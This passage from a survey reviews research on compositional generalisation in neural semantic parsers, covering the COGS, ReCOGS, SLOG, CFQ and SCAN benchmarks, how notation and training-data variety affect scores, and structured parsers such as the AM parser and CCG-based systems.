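The 18 lexical types average about 41%, and the three structural types average 0%. Giving each tested word 100 examples raised the transformer's overall score to 63%, but the extra examples added no new structures, so they could only help with the lexical types. A transformer with nearly five times as many weights did worse, averaging 20%, and its scores varied greatly between runs.

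The networks did worse with names than with common nouns, which surprised Kim and Linzen because a name is simpler to translate. The logical form of a sentence about Paula just contains "Paula", with no numbered variable for her. On sentences with deeper nesting, 90.3% of the errors came from ending the answer too early, and only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong variable numbers.

### Training the same network better

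Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, showed that much of the lexical failure came from how Kim and Linzen had trained their transformer. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the network's loss, a measure of its error, had not improved for five checks on held-back sentences from the ordinary grammar. A network learns those sentences early, so training ended while its ability to generalise was still growing. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, the score rose from 35% to 65%.

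They then fixed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and changed the relative size of the word and position vectors. They also removed label smoothing, which discourages a network from becoming too confident. With these changes the transformer reliably scored 81% across seeds. In the original code, changing the seed from 1 to 2 had cut the score to 2.5%.

Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the vectors. All three scored 100% on ordinary sentences, but 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalisation set. The researchers therefore had to use the generalisation set to find out what worked, which they admitted risks tuning a network to its test. They called for future datasets to include a separate validation set for generalisation.

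A score of 81% is close to the most a network can reach without any structural generalisation. A network that gets all 18 lexical types right and all three structural types wrong scores 18/21, or 85.7%. The transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored about 95% on the lexical types and 0% on each of the structural ones.

*BART* and *T5*, two networks pretrained on large amounts of text, showed the same pattern. BART scored 91% and T5 97% on the lexical types, but both scored 0% on subject modifiers and on deeper embedded sentences. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes the lexical types as "smart template filling" and the structural ones as a more thorough test of human-like language use. This understates the difficulty of the lexical types, since recurrent networks failed to put "jump" into slots where it had never appeared. But once a standard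 transformer could do this, an average over 21 types was no longer very informative. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that deeper networks generally did better on compositional tasks, including COGS, but that most of the gain came from the first few layers.

Changing the network's output format can also help. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) had the network label each word of the sentence instead of writing out the logical form. One label gave the distance from the word to the one it depends on. A simple conversion turns the labels into the logical form, and the best network trained this way scored 78.4%.

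### Three features of the notation that carry no meaning

*ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) tests how the notation used for logical forms affects COGS scores. COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out what a sentence means. Because meaning can't be observed directly, the network is scored on whether it produces one particular string of symbols, though many other strings would express the same meaning. Wu and colleagues looked for features of the COGS strings that affect scores without contributing to meaning, and changed them one at a time, training each network from 20 random seeds.

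The simplest is a redundant prefix. COGS writes the variable x4 as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and "4", although the number alone identifies it. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore, their transformer's score rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on a name first seen in isolation and then tested as an object, and from 74.4% to 91.9% on names seen as subjects and tested as objects. This may explain why names had been so hard. In the training answers, a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times but by "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times, and a decoder that has learned this pattern tends to write "x" where a name belongs. The change did little to improve scores on the structural types.

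The second feature is length. In COGS, sentences with more nesting are also longer, and because variables are numbered by word position, their logical forms contain numbers that never appeared in training. If the highest number in training is 47, the network's vector for "48" is still the random one it started with. To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which made the examples longer without adding nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples added, both the LSTM and the transformer did far better on deeper nesting than any earlier system in their comparison, the best of which had scored 25% on embedded sentences and 35% on modifiers. This fits Kim and Linzen's finding that most errors on deep sentences came from models ending their output too early.

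Numbering by position also affects the test of subject modifiers. Objects come late in a sentence, so in training the network sees modifiers only with fairly high numbers, and it learns to expect them there. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on the original data never once put a modifier straight after the semicolon, where a modified subject requires it. They tried three additions to the training data:

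- They moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent". The transformer's score on subject modifiers rose from 0% to 18.6%, and the LSTM's from 0% to 8.1%.
- They also inserted the filler word "um" into these sentences to shift the numbering further. The scores rose slightly, to 20.5% and 8.7%.
- In a separate test they added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The transformer reached 24.7% and the LSTM 54.9%. When the logical form used the same label for these phrases as for "on the table", the scores were 82.7% and 88.7%.

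Wu and colleagues concluded that the poor results on this type were mostly due to the way COGS names its variables. Their first experiment supports that sort of claim well, because it changed only the notation. The examples added for subject modifiers also changed the evidence available to the network. A sentence that opens with "The box in the tent" shows the network a modified noun phrase before the verb, and "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" shows it a modified subject. Much of the structure in the final test is therefore no longer new, so the variable names alone can't account for the high scores.

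### ReCOGS and the question of neutrality

Wu and colleagues used their findings to build a revised benchmark, ReCOGS. It drops the redundant prefix, adds the long joined examples, and includes the fronted objects and the "um"s, but not the "painting" phrases. It also replaces position numbers with random ones, used consistently within each example. The logical form of "A baby planned to crawl", for example, might be:

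`baby(31) ; plan(8) AND agent(8, 31) AND xcomp(8, 22) AND crawl(22) AND agent(22, 31)`

Here 31 is the baby, 8 the planning, and 22 the crawling that the baby plans. A new scoring rule, Semantic Exact Match, ignores the order of the parts and accepts an answer if consistently renaming its variables can turn it into the correct one. `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` does not, because it describes two things instead of one.

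ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall, although accuracy was above zero on every generalisation type. On subject modifiers, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. When Wu and colleagues put the position numbers back, both networks improved considerably. The original numbering had therefore made some of the task easier, because a network could copy word positions instead of tracking which variable stood for which thing.

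Every notation for meaning makes some steps easier and others harder, so no test of meaning can be neutral about notation. Kim and Linzen chose position numbers to help the networks, which would otherwise have had to pick arbitrary names for variables. Researchers can change the notation, keep the meaning fixed, and see which failures remain. Removing the "x" largely eliminated the failures on names, so those failures were weak evidence that networks cannot interpret sentences. They still reveal something about how the networks learn, because an extra letter would hardly confuse a person who knew the rules.

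Reformatting the logical forms in COGS only works if their meaning stays the same. Wu and colleagues criticised a popular variable-free version of COGS for not preserving meaning. In that version, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`, which would also be true if one zebra needed another zebra to walk. Networks score highly on this version partly because they don't have to show that the two zebras are the same. A reviewer of ReCOGS worried that researchers would keep reformatting the data to gain a few points. Wu and colleagues accepted the risk, but argued that if the formulas stay equivalent, failures that persist through the reformatting are likely to reveal deep limitations.

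### Is the subject-modifier test fair?

The failure on subject modifiers persisted, but it is unclear whether a learner should be expected to get them right. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that sees modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that subjects can't have them. Kim and Linzen acknowledged that their test may be harder than anything children face. In a collection of speech to children, they found 13 modified subjects and over 100 modified objects, along with many fragments such as "a disk from a game". They did not test whether people would generalise without having heard any modified subjects, so there is no human score to compare with.

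A stricter objection is based on a 2019 definition of fairness by Atticus Geiger and others, which requires the training set to include each operation applied to every kind of argument that appears with it in the test. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that all three structural types in COGS fail this standard, but they consider it too strict. They also think it premature to blame the transformer, and attribute the difficulty to the small variety of structures in the training data.

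Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, studied the question without training a network. They gave each word an address, the chain of grammatical relations that leads to it from the main verb, and checked whether the training data contained each test sentence's pattern of addresses and each word at its address. Only 26% of the test sentences met both conditions. They then merged addresses to see which distinctions a learner would have to ignore. When they treated agents, themes and recipients as the same kind of position and ignored how deeply they were embedded, nearly all the sentences in which a noun changes roles, such as the hedgehog ones, passed, as did 92% of those with subject modifiers.

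This weakens the case that the test is unfair. A learner that has learned from other nouns that subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase has most of what it needs for "The cake on the table burned". But the analysis covered only 22% of the deeper modifiers. Maeda and colleagues could cover nearly all of them only by also treating "in", "on" and "beside" as the same relation, which they considered too crude. They chose the mergers by hand, however, and the analysis shows what the data would support under a given assumption, not what a network will learn.

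A system with built-in grammar can also fail on subject modifiers. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes one based on combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word's category specifies what it can combine with and on which side. The system scored 100% on every lexical type and solved both kinds of deeper nesting, but scored 0% on subject modifiers. In its training data, modified noun phrases always combined with the verb from its right, and the system never learned to combine them from its left.

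### A transformer written by hand

The failures above could mean that a transformer can't represent the solution, or only that training doesn't find it. In 2025, one researcher tested the first possibility by writing the solution by hand in RASP. The operations of this programming language match what the parts of a transformer can compute, so the program could in principle be converted into a transformer's weights.

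The program starts with a table of the grammatical classes each word can belong to. Its encoder compares the sentence with 19 patterns, such as "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase", each of which corresponds to a training sentence. It handles modifiers with one rule, without building a tree in which "the cake on the table" is a unit. When looking for the nouns that belong to the verb, it skips any that follow a preposition. In "The cake on the table burned", it skips "table", which leaves "the cake burned". The researcher could see the need for such a rule just from training sentences like "Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma", where "tree" separates "box" from "Emma". The decoder then writes the logical form one symbol at a time, and can repeat its steps for as many levels of nesting as there are.

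The program scored 99.9% on the COGS generalisation set, with 100% on subject modifiers, 98.4% on deeper modifiers and 99.9% on deeper embedded sentences. It scored 99.6% on the version of ReCOGS with position numbers. Kim and Linzen had suggested that the structural types might require networks with a built-in tree structure, but the program's scores show that they do not. The scores don't test whether word classes can be learned, since the researcher supplied them.

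The same researcher also trained 20 ordinary transformers with Wu and colleagues' design on that version of ReCOGS. They averaged 19.7% on subject modifiers, 40.2% on deeper modifiers and 52.4% on deeper embedded sentences. Adding one or two layers did not improve the score on subject modifiers. A transformer can therefore express a solution that it does not learn from ordinary training on these data. This leaves open Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a network would end up with a systematic procedure.

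The trained networks' mistakes suggest that they had instead learned to match flat patterns like the program's, without the rule for skipping nouns after a preposition. Among sentences with one verb and a modified agent before it, the researcher examined the 767 answers that contained a single mistake. The network got the agent wrong in 765 of them, and in 740 of those it had chosen the noun nearest the verb. Given "The baby on the rug smiled", for example, it would make the rug the agent of "smiled".

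If that is right, subjects are not a special case, and a modifier in any new place between the verb and its nouns should cause errors. The researcher tested this with sentences like "Emma gave the girl on the boat a cake", after training in which only the thing given had modifiers in sentences of this form. Ten transformers averaged 13%. Adding such sentences to the training data did not significantly change performance on subject modifiers, which then averaged 22%.

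## SLOG: sentence structures absent from training

Most of COGS tests whether a network can put a known word into a familiar sentence pattern. Only three of its 21 generalisation types test structures absent from training, and Moisio and colleagues count only one of these as properly structural. New structures are harder because the network has no learned pattern to put the words into, but a network can fail on them completely and still have a high average on COGS.

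*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests only sentence structures absent from training. It keeps the task and logical forms of COGS and adds 14 structural types to the existing three. The training sentences use common English structures, and the test sentences mostly use rarer ones.

### Seventeen types in four groups

Six types test nesting depth, using three kinds of nesting. Embedded sentences and chains of modifiers come from COGS. The third kind is centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". Here the dog chased the cat and the cat held the mouse, so the words that belong together are far apart. Training sentences have up to two levels of nesting or four, and test sentences have three, or between five and twelve. A failure at three levels cannot be due to sentences being longer than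 any in training. People rarely go beyond two levels of centre embedding, but Li and colleagues wanted to test knowledge of grammar rather than reproduce the limits of human memory.

Four types put modifiers in new positions. SLOG uses both phrases like "on the table" and relative clauses, which are clauses that modify a noun, such as "that froze". These modify direct objects in training ("Noah saw the cat that froze") but subjects ("The cat that froze smiled") or indirect objects in the test.

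Two types concern extraction. In "Who did Emma love?", "who" comes first but stands for the person loved, whose name would normally follow the verb. Linguists say the object has been extracted, leaving a gap. The training set has gaps for subjects and direct objects, and the test set adds gaps for indirect objects, as in "Who did Noah give the cake to?"

The last five types are "who" or "what" questions with familiar gaps, but their verbs or phrases have appeared only in statements in training. The hardest type for most models has the gap inside an embedded sentence, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found?"

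Each type has 1,000 test sentences. The longest test sentence has 61 tokens (words or punctuation marks), compared with 28 in training, and the longest logical form has 599 tokens, compared with 229 in training.

### What the training set contains

SLOG's training set includes relative clauses and questions. Li and colleagues sampled 10,607 new sentences, such as "Noah saw the cat that froze", "Who saw the cat?" and "What did Emma see?", and added four fifths of them to the COGS training data, bringing it from 24,155 examples to 32,755. SLOG withholds particular positions and combinations, so a network has to extend constructions that it has already seen. Two later papers by Wei, *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) and the earlier *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, wrongly describe the training set as that of COGS, with no relative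 clauses or questions.

Li and colleagues also added 200 standalone noun phrases with a modifier, such as "the cat on the table". Wu and colleagues had objected that modifiers in COGS appear only with late variable numbers. The added phrases respond to this objection and give the network a hint that modifiers aren't tied to objects.

One of SLOG's structure types, relative clauses that modify subjects, is new only in the main clause. The training sentences with centre embedding already include such clauses, as in "Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased", where "the horse that the dog liked" is the subject of "chased".

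### The original scores

Li and colleagues tested four models, with five random seeds each. They trained a transformer from scratch, using Kim and Linzen's design and the better training settings of Csordás and colleagues. T5 and LLaMA, which has seven billion weights, were pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. The AM parser has built-in rules for combining meanings. All four scored over 99% on new sentences of the same kind as those in training. The scoring ignored the order of the parts of a logical form and the names of variables.

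Averaging the accuracy of the types in each group gives these scores:

| Group | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth (6 types) | 28% | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| Modifier position (4) | 19% | 23% | 46% | 70% |
| Extraction (2) | 24% | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Questions (5) | 34% | 72% | 28% | 57% |
| All 17 types | 27% | 41% | 40% | 71% |

The transformers all scored above 90% on modifiers nested three deep. On centre embedding at the same depth, the one trained from scratch scored 0%, although its training data included centre embeddings two and four levels deep. At greater depths, the transformers failed partly because of length. None of them got a deeper sentence right if its logical form was longer than any in training. When the logical form was no longer than those in training, T5 got 37% of the nested modifiers right, 18% of the embedded sentences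 and none of the centre embeddings. The AM parser got all the deeper sentences right, including those with longer logical forms.

The errors with modifiers depended on what came between a verb and its nouns. All three transformers scored above 95% on sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat", where the modifier comes after the verb and both its nouns. They scored between 5% and 36% on sentences like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where "the mat" comes between "gave" and "a fish". On sentences like "A cat on a mat ate a fish", the transformer trained from scratch scored 0%, T5 1% and LLaMA 29%. Given "A cat on the mat froze", the transformers often interpreted the mat as the thing that froze, as ordinary transformers did on ReCOGS.

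Frequent strings in the training answers caused other errors. For questions about an indirect object, such as "Who did Noah give the cake to?", T5 marked "who" as the thing given in 94.6% of cases, following the pattern of the direct-object questions in its training data.

The scores of pretrained models are hard to interpret because the training text of T5 and LLaMA must have included many modified subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate generalisation from earlier exposure. Centre embedding of five or more levels is a cleaner test, since anything beyond three levels is very rare in real text, and both models scored 0% on it.

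Notation affects scores on SLOG, as it did on COGS. When Li and colleagues retrained the models on logical forms without variables, T5 rose to 73% overall and LLaMA to 71%. On subjects with modifiers like "on a mat", T5 went from 1% to 73% and LLaMA from 29% to 93%. The transformer trained from scratch stayed at 0% on those sentences and reached only 29% overall, so the notation seems to have let the pretrained models use what they had learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues advise against this notation because it can be ambiguous, although SLOG avoids the ambiguity by never repeating a noun within a sentence. Deep centre embedding remained hard, with T5 scoring 8% and LLaMA 9%. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), extra pretraining on rearranging sentences raised T5's score on these sentences by 8 or 14 percentage points,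 depending on the version.

### Are sequence-to-sequence models to blame?

Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller had argued in 2022, in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, that the failures reflect a general limitation of such models. Their evidence came from the three structural types in COGS, and much of it rules out other explanations.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because the sentences with modified subjects are no longer than those in training. To check whether the logical forms caused the failure, Yao and Koller replaced them with two simpler outputs, the sentence's syntax tree and a list of its word classes, such as determiner, noun and preposition. BART and T5 still failed. In the word-class task, T5 labelled "on" as a verb in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", as though the sentence had the same structure as one from training. Both networks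 scored 0% on subject modifiers in this task, while labelling each word with its most common class scores 92%.

Yao and Koller then tested whether the encoder or the decoder caused the failures. They froze BART's encoder and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from its vectors which noun plays which role for which verb. When the probe's training data included some of the new structures, it got 82% of the sentences with modified subjects completely right, compared with 25% when random vectors replaced the encoder's. Yao and Koller concluded that the encoder captures the structure but the decoder doesn't learn to use it. BART still scored 0% on subject modifiers when it was given the correct syntax tree as input.

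The probe results also suggest that the training data are part of the problem. When Yao and Koller trained the probe only on the original COGS training data, it scored 0% on modified subjects. This is the same generalisation failure seen in sequence-to-sequence decoders, although the probe is not one.

T5 scored 95% or more on all three structural types when it only had to answer questions such as "What did Noah eat?" by copying words from the sentence. Yao and Koller attributed these scores to shortcuts, such as copying everything to the left of the verb. They made a harder version from sentences like "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", where only the tense shows that Oliver, not Noah, slept. The training set had three of the four combinations of tenses, and the test set had the fourth. BART scored 37% and T5 16%. A model that could answer only with phrases from the correct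 syntax tree scored 100%.

The evidence supports a claim about how these networks learn from these data more strongly than a claim about the architecture. The hand-written RASP program for COGS shows that a transformer's operations are enough to handle modified subjects. T5 scored 100% on the three structural types when trained with added examples from CSL, a data-augmentation method that recombines the training data by grammatical rules, but it still handled only the depths those examples contained. Yao and Koller acknowledged that experiments on a finite set of models can support but not prove a claim about the whole class.

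### A parser that composes by construction

The AM parser divides parsing between a neural network and a small set of fixed operations. Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022), in *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, applied it to COGS after it had done well on ordinary English. They turned each logical form into a graph, with a node for each thing or event and labelled links between the nodes.

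For each word, the neural network predicts a fragment of this graph. The fragment for "burned" is an event node with an empty slot for the thing that burns. The network also predicts a tree that determines which fragments combine. Two operations then build the meaning. Apply fills an empty slot with the main node of another fragment, and Modify attaches an optional fragment, such as "on the table", to a node. After Modify, the main node of "the cake on the table" is still the cake, so Apply can put it into the slot of "burned" just as it would "the cake". The network does not have to generate a string of symbols, and if it predicts the right fragments and tree, the resulting meaning will be correct.

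With pretrained word vectors and 100 training examples of each tested word, the parser scored 98% on COGS overall. It scored 100% on more deeply embedded sentences, 99% on more deeply nested modifiers and 78% on modified subjects. With one example of each word, the structural scores hardly changed but the overall score fell to 78%. Unlike the transformers, which struggled with structure, the parser typically got the form of the meaning right but inserted the wrong word, for instance "kennel" where it needed "hedgehog".

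Even with built-in operations, the parser got only 41% of the deeper modifiers right when it had no information about how far apart two words were. A verb like "said" has one slot for an embedded sentence, so it is clear where the sentence goes, but a noun can take any number of modifiers, and the network has to choose the right noun for each. Weißenhorn and colleagues fixed this by giving the network the distances between words.

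On SLOG, the parser scored 0% on questions like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" The link from "saw" to "what" has to cross "say", and this version can only build trees whose links don't cross. A version that allows crossing links scored 36% on these questions but did worse than the first on most other types. On questions about the objects of verbs like "sell", accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random seed. In "What did Emma sell to Liam?" the parser could choose a fragment for "sell" that made "what" the seller, because that fragment was much more common in training. Li and colleagues concluded that the parser handles new combinations of fragments but is sensitive to how often each fragment occurs.

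### Learning to combine phrases

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* replaces the fixed operations with a network that learns to combine phrases. A frozen copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, turns each word into a vector. The system then replaces each vector with one of 32 codes, which discards most of what BERT has gathered from the rest of the sentence. A small network repeatedly updates each word's state using that state and those of the adjacent words. It uses the same weights everywhere and takes up to 60 steps, so structure has to emerge from many local interactions. The system learns about 81,000 weights.

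Much of the grammar is still built in. Wei chose the 24 grammatical categories that the network can assign, and fixed procedures turn the categories into a logical form. The network learns to combine phrases by training to reproduce the steps of a conventional parser, which combines the categories using hand-written rules.

It scored 67.3%, close to the AM parser, and its average hardly varied across ten seeds. It scored 100% on all six depth types. It also scored 100% on relative clauses with an indirect-object gap, as in "Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where the AM parser scored 0%. It scored 0% on subjects with modifiers like "on the table" and 4.7% on subjects with relative clauses. It also scored 0% on three types of question: those about the direct object of a verb like "give", those about its indirect object, and those with a gap in an embedded sentence.

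Some types with middling scores turned out to combine patterns the system had solved with patterns it had not. The system scored 41.4% on questions with modified noun phrases. Wei sorted the 1,000 sentences by grammatical pattern and found that it had got all 414 questions about subjects right and all 586 questions about the objects of active verbs wrong. This fits with *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022), where a test sentence tended to be hard if it contained a local structure absent from training, and different models failed on the same sentences.

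The training set contains questions, including "What did Emma see?", which contradicts Wei's explanation for the failures on questions. Wei argues that an active verb changes category when it loses its object in a question, and that the system never saw this because the training set has no questions. A network trained without any could hardly have learned the categories that Wei reserved for question words and relative clauses, or scored 100% on a type that depends on them. The cause of the failures is still unknown.

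Wei gives the same explanation for subjects as for the system's failure on COGS. The explanation is better founded here, because modified noun phrases followed the main verb in every training sentence.

### Building in the direction of combination

Wei's second system uses fixed rules again, but makes them directional. In combinatory categorial grammar, the category of "chased" specifies that the verb takes an object on its right and then a subject on its left. The AM parser's operations do not depend on which side a phrase is on. Wei predicted that direction would help most on tests that move phrases to new positions.

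This system has 26 categories and 37 fixed rules for combining them. The only part that learns is a layer of about 30,000 weights that assigns a category to each word, again on top of a frozen language model. With BERT it scored 75.9%, and with DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger model, 90.7%. The group averages show where the systems differ:

| Group | AM parser | Learned combination | Directed rules, BERT | Directed rules, DeBERTa |
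|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Modifier position | 70% | 51% | 83% | 85% |
| Extraction | 21% | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| Questions | 57% | 48% | 76% | 92% |

With BERT, the directed system beat the AM parser on all four types of modifier position and both types of extraction, but did worse on all six types of nesting depth. Wei reads this as evidence that direction is responsible. But the two systems also differ in how they train, how many categories they use and how they produce the logical form, and Wei concedes that nobody can remove direction from the grammar to isolate its effect. Most of the loss on nesting depth came from embedded sentences, where the directed system averaged about 18% and single runs ranged from 0% to 99.6%. An unstable choice of categories explains that better than any disadvantage of encoding direction.

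DeBERTa fixed much of this, raising accuracy to 82% on sentences embedded three levels deep and to 65% on those embedded five or more. But accuracy on relative clauses modifying subjects fell from 62% to 52%. Two of the large language models Wei tried scored about 70% overall, below their smaller versions.

Comparing Wei's two systems is more informative about learning, because both use BERT and nearly the same categories, but one learns to combine phrases and the other has rules for it. The learned system scored 0% both on subjects with modifiers like "on the table" and on questions about the direct objects of verbs like "give", while the rule-based system scored 93% and 96%. The rule that joins a subject to its verb applies to any noun phrase, modified or not, so the rule-based system did not need training sentences in which a modified noun phrase comes before the verb.

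## How the variety of the training data changes the result

Gaps in the training data cause several of the failures on COGS and SLOG. Perhaps ordinary networks can generalise systematically, but the benchmarks' training data was not varied enough for them to learn how. Researchers have tested this by keeping a network's design fixed and changing its training data.

### Atoms, compounds and CFQ

The splits in SCAN and COGS each withhold something that a researcher picked by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a measure of how new a test set's combinations are and used it to build splits. They applied it to their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network reads a question such as "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, and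 writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. Running the query on Freebase, a public database of facts, gives the answer.

A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call the single rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. In "Who directed Inception?", the atoms include the verb "direct", the name "Inception" and the pattern "Who [verb] [name]", and one of the compounds is "Who directed [name]?" They argue that a good test has the same atoms as the training set, in similar proportions, but different compounds. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

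To compare the training set with the test set, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the frequency of item k in the training set and qₖ is its frequency in the test set. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is one minus the coefficient, with a different α for atoms and compounds:

- atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated from the frequencies of the atoms
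- compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated from the weighted frequencies of the compounds

Because α is low for compounds, compound divergence depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose a test set contains two compounds equally often. If one of them never occurs in training, the compound divergence is 0.46. If that compound makes up 1% of the training set, the divergence drops to 0.13. With an α of 0.5, the same change would only lower the divergence from 0.29 to 0.23.

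Keysers and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that builds a split one example at a time, to make compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On CFQ, these maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits reached a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0 for a random split. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted the method to non-synthetic datasets by requiring every atom to appear at least once in training.

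The table shows mean accuracy on the two kinds of split, for CFQ and for a version of SCAN that Keysers and colleagues divided in the same way. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

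On CFQ, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, while on SCAN it stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then dropped. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between CFQ splits, compared with 11% to 22% for the difference in length between training and test examples.

Every network failed some questions that combined familiar parts in ways missing from the training set. One was "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?" The training set had 2,331 questions with "sibling of" a named person and 1,222 with a named person's "parent", but none with "What sibling". One network instead produced a query for a sibling of M0 who was a sibling of M1's parent. Every network also failed "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" Training questions often had two joined verbs or two joined names, but never both. The network left out the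 part about editing M1. Leaving out a clause was the most common type of error.

### More data of the same kind

In these experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 80,000 training examples for CFQ and 6,000 for SCAN. In *\*-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on between 10,000 and nearly 900,000 CFQ-style questions. Even with the largest training set, error rates at a modest compound divergence of 0.2 were about ten times those on a random split.

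More data did help, though. On random splits, errors stopped falling somewhere between 100,000 and 300,000 examples, but on the harder, high-divergence splits they were still falling at the largest training sizes. Tsarkov and colleagues kept the transformer's size and the number of training steps fixed, and they suspect that this caused most of the levelling off. Their results therefore don't show how well a larger network would do.

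They also expanded the language, using random splits. Adding 326 rules, nearly all for new words and database properties, raised the error rate somewhat. Adding only 43 rules, mostly for new sentence constructions, raised it much more, almost to the level reached by adding both sets. New constructions were harder than new words, as on COGS and SLOG, even though this test did not withhold any constructions from training.

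Adding data from a related but wider set of questions had a limited effect. When Tsarkov and colleagues added questions with unfamiliar words or constructions to 10,000 target examples, a transformer improved, but the more the added questions differed from the target, the higher the error rate at which it levelled off. With 100,000 target examples, adding a very large number of these questions made the results worse. Repeating the target examples until they made up half of the training data prevented most of the harm, but the gains remained small.

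The amount and variety of training data are easy to confuse, because a larger random sample usually contains more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the two for networks that classify images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They found that training on more combinations of shapes, colours and other properties improved generalisation, but training on more images of the same combinations did not.

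### More verbs around "jump"

In the "jump" split of SCAN, the network can learn how verbs like "jump" combine with modifiers only from "walk", "look" and "run". In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues added new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules and have their own actions. They removed some of the original examples to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared in training only once, on its own, and the 7,706 test commands did not change.

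As the number of verbs increased, the transformer and the LSTM both improved to near-perfect accuracy. With 100 verbs in the training set, Patel and colleagues also tried ten isolated verbs at once, and their best transformer got 94.5% of the test commands right. The networks failed with the original few verbs and succeeded with 100, whether the single example was "jump" or a longer command such as "jump twice".

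The networks' word vectors offer a partial explanation. Lake and Baroni had found that their recurrent network did not group "jump" with the other verbs. In the networks of Patel and colleagues, the vector for "jump" moved closer to the other verbs' vectors as the number of verbs grew. It is less clear why this happens, but a network with three verbs may be able to learn separately how each one behaves, which would be harder with a hundred.

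The added verbs had to appear in enough combinations. Transformers still did well when some verbs were several times as common as others, but they struggled when 10% of the verbs had 500 examples each in combination with other words, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. When the data had many verbs, spread evenly, a transformer reached high accuracy with about 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. Larger networks tended to fit the training commands but do worse on the "jump" commands (overfitting), and adding more verbs reduced this problem.

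Patel and colleagues then tested whether a network keeps this ability after further training on only a few verbs. They trained a transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and afterwards on the original SCAN training set. The transformer did very badly on "jump" when they let all the weights change in the second stage, but its accuracy was nearly perfect when they froze everything except the word vectors and the output layer. The first stage had therefore taught it rules that it could apply to a new verb, but training all the weights on a few verbs undid this.

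Variety may also partly explain why a well-trained transformer handles isolated words in COGS but not "jump" in SCAN. The COGS training set uses 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names in sentences. When Patel and colleagues cut the number of these words but kept the training set at 2,500 examples, accuracy on the isolated words fell.

### Measuring variety as entropy

The number of verbs is a crude measure of variety, since a hundred verbs add little if one of them appears in almost every command. In *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, Wold, Charpentier and Simon used a measure that also reflects how evenly the verbs are distributed.

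They altered SCAN to have eight verbs: "look", "jump", "run", "walk", "sprint", "crawl", "squat" and "lunge". They dropped "turn" because it combines with other words differently. Every command has two halves joined by "and" or "after", with one verb in each half, as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left".

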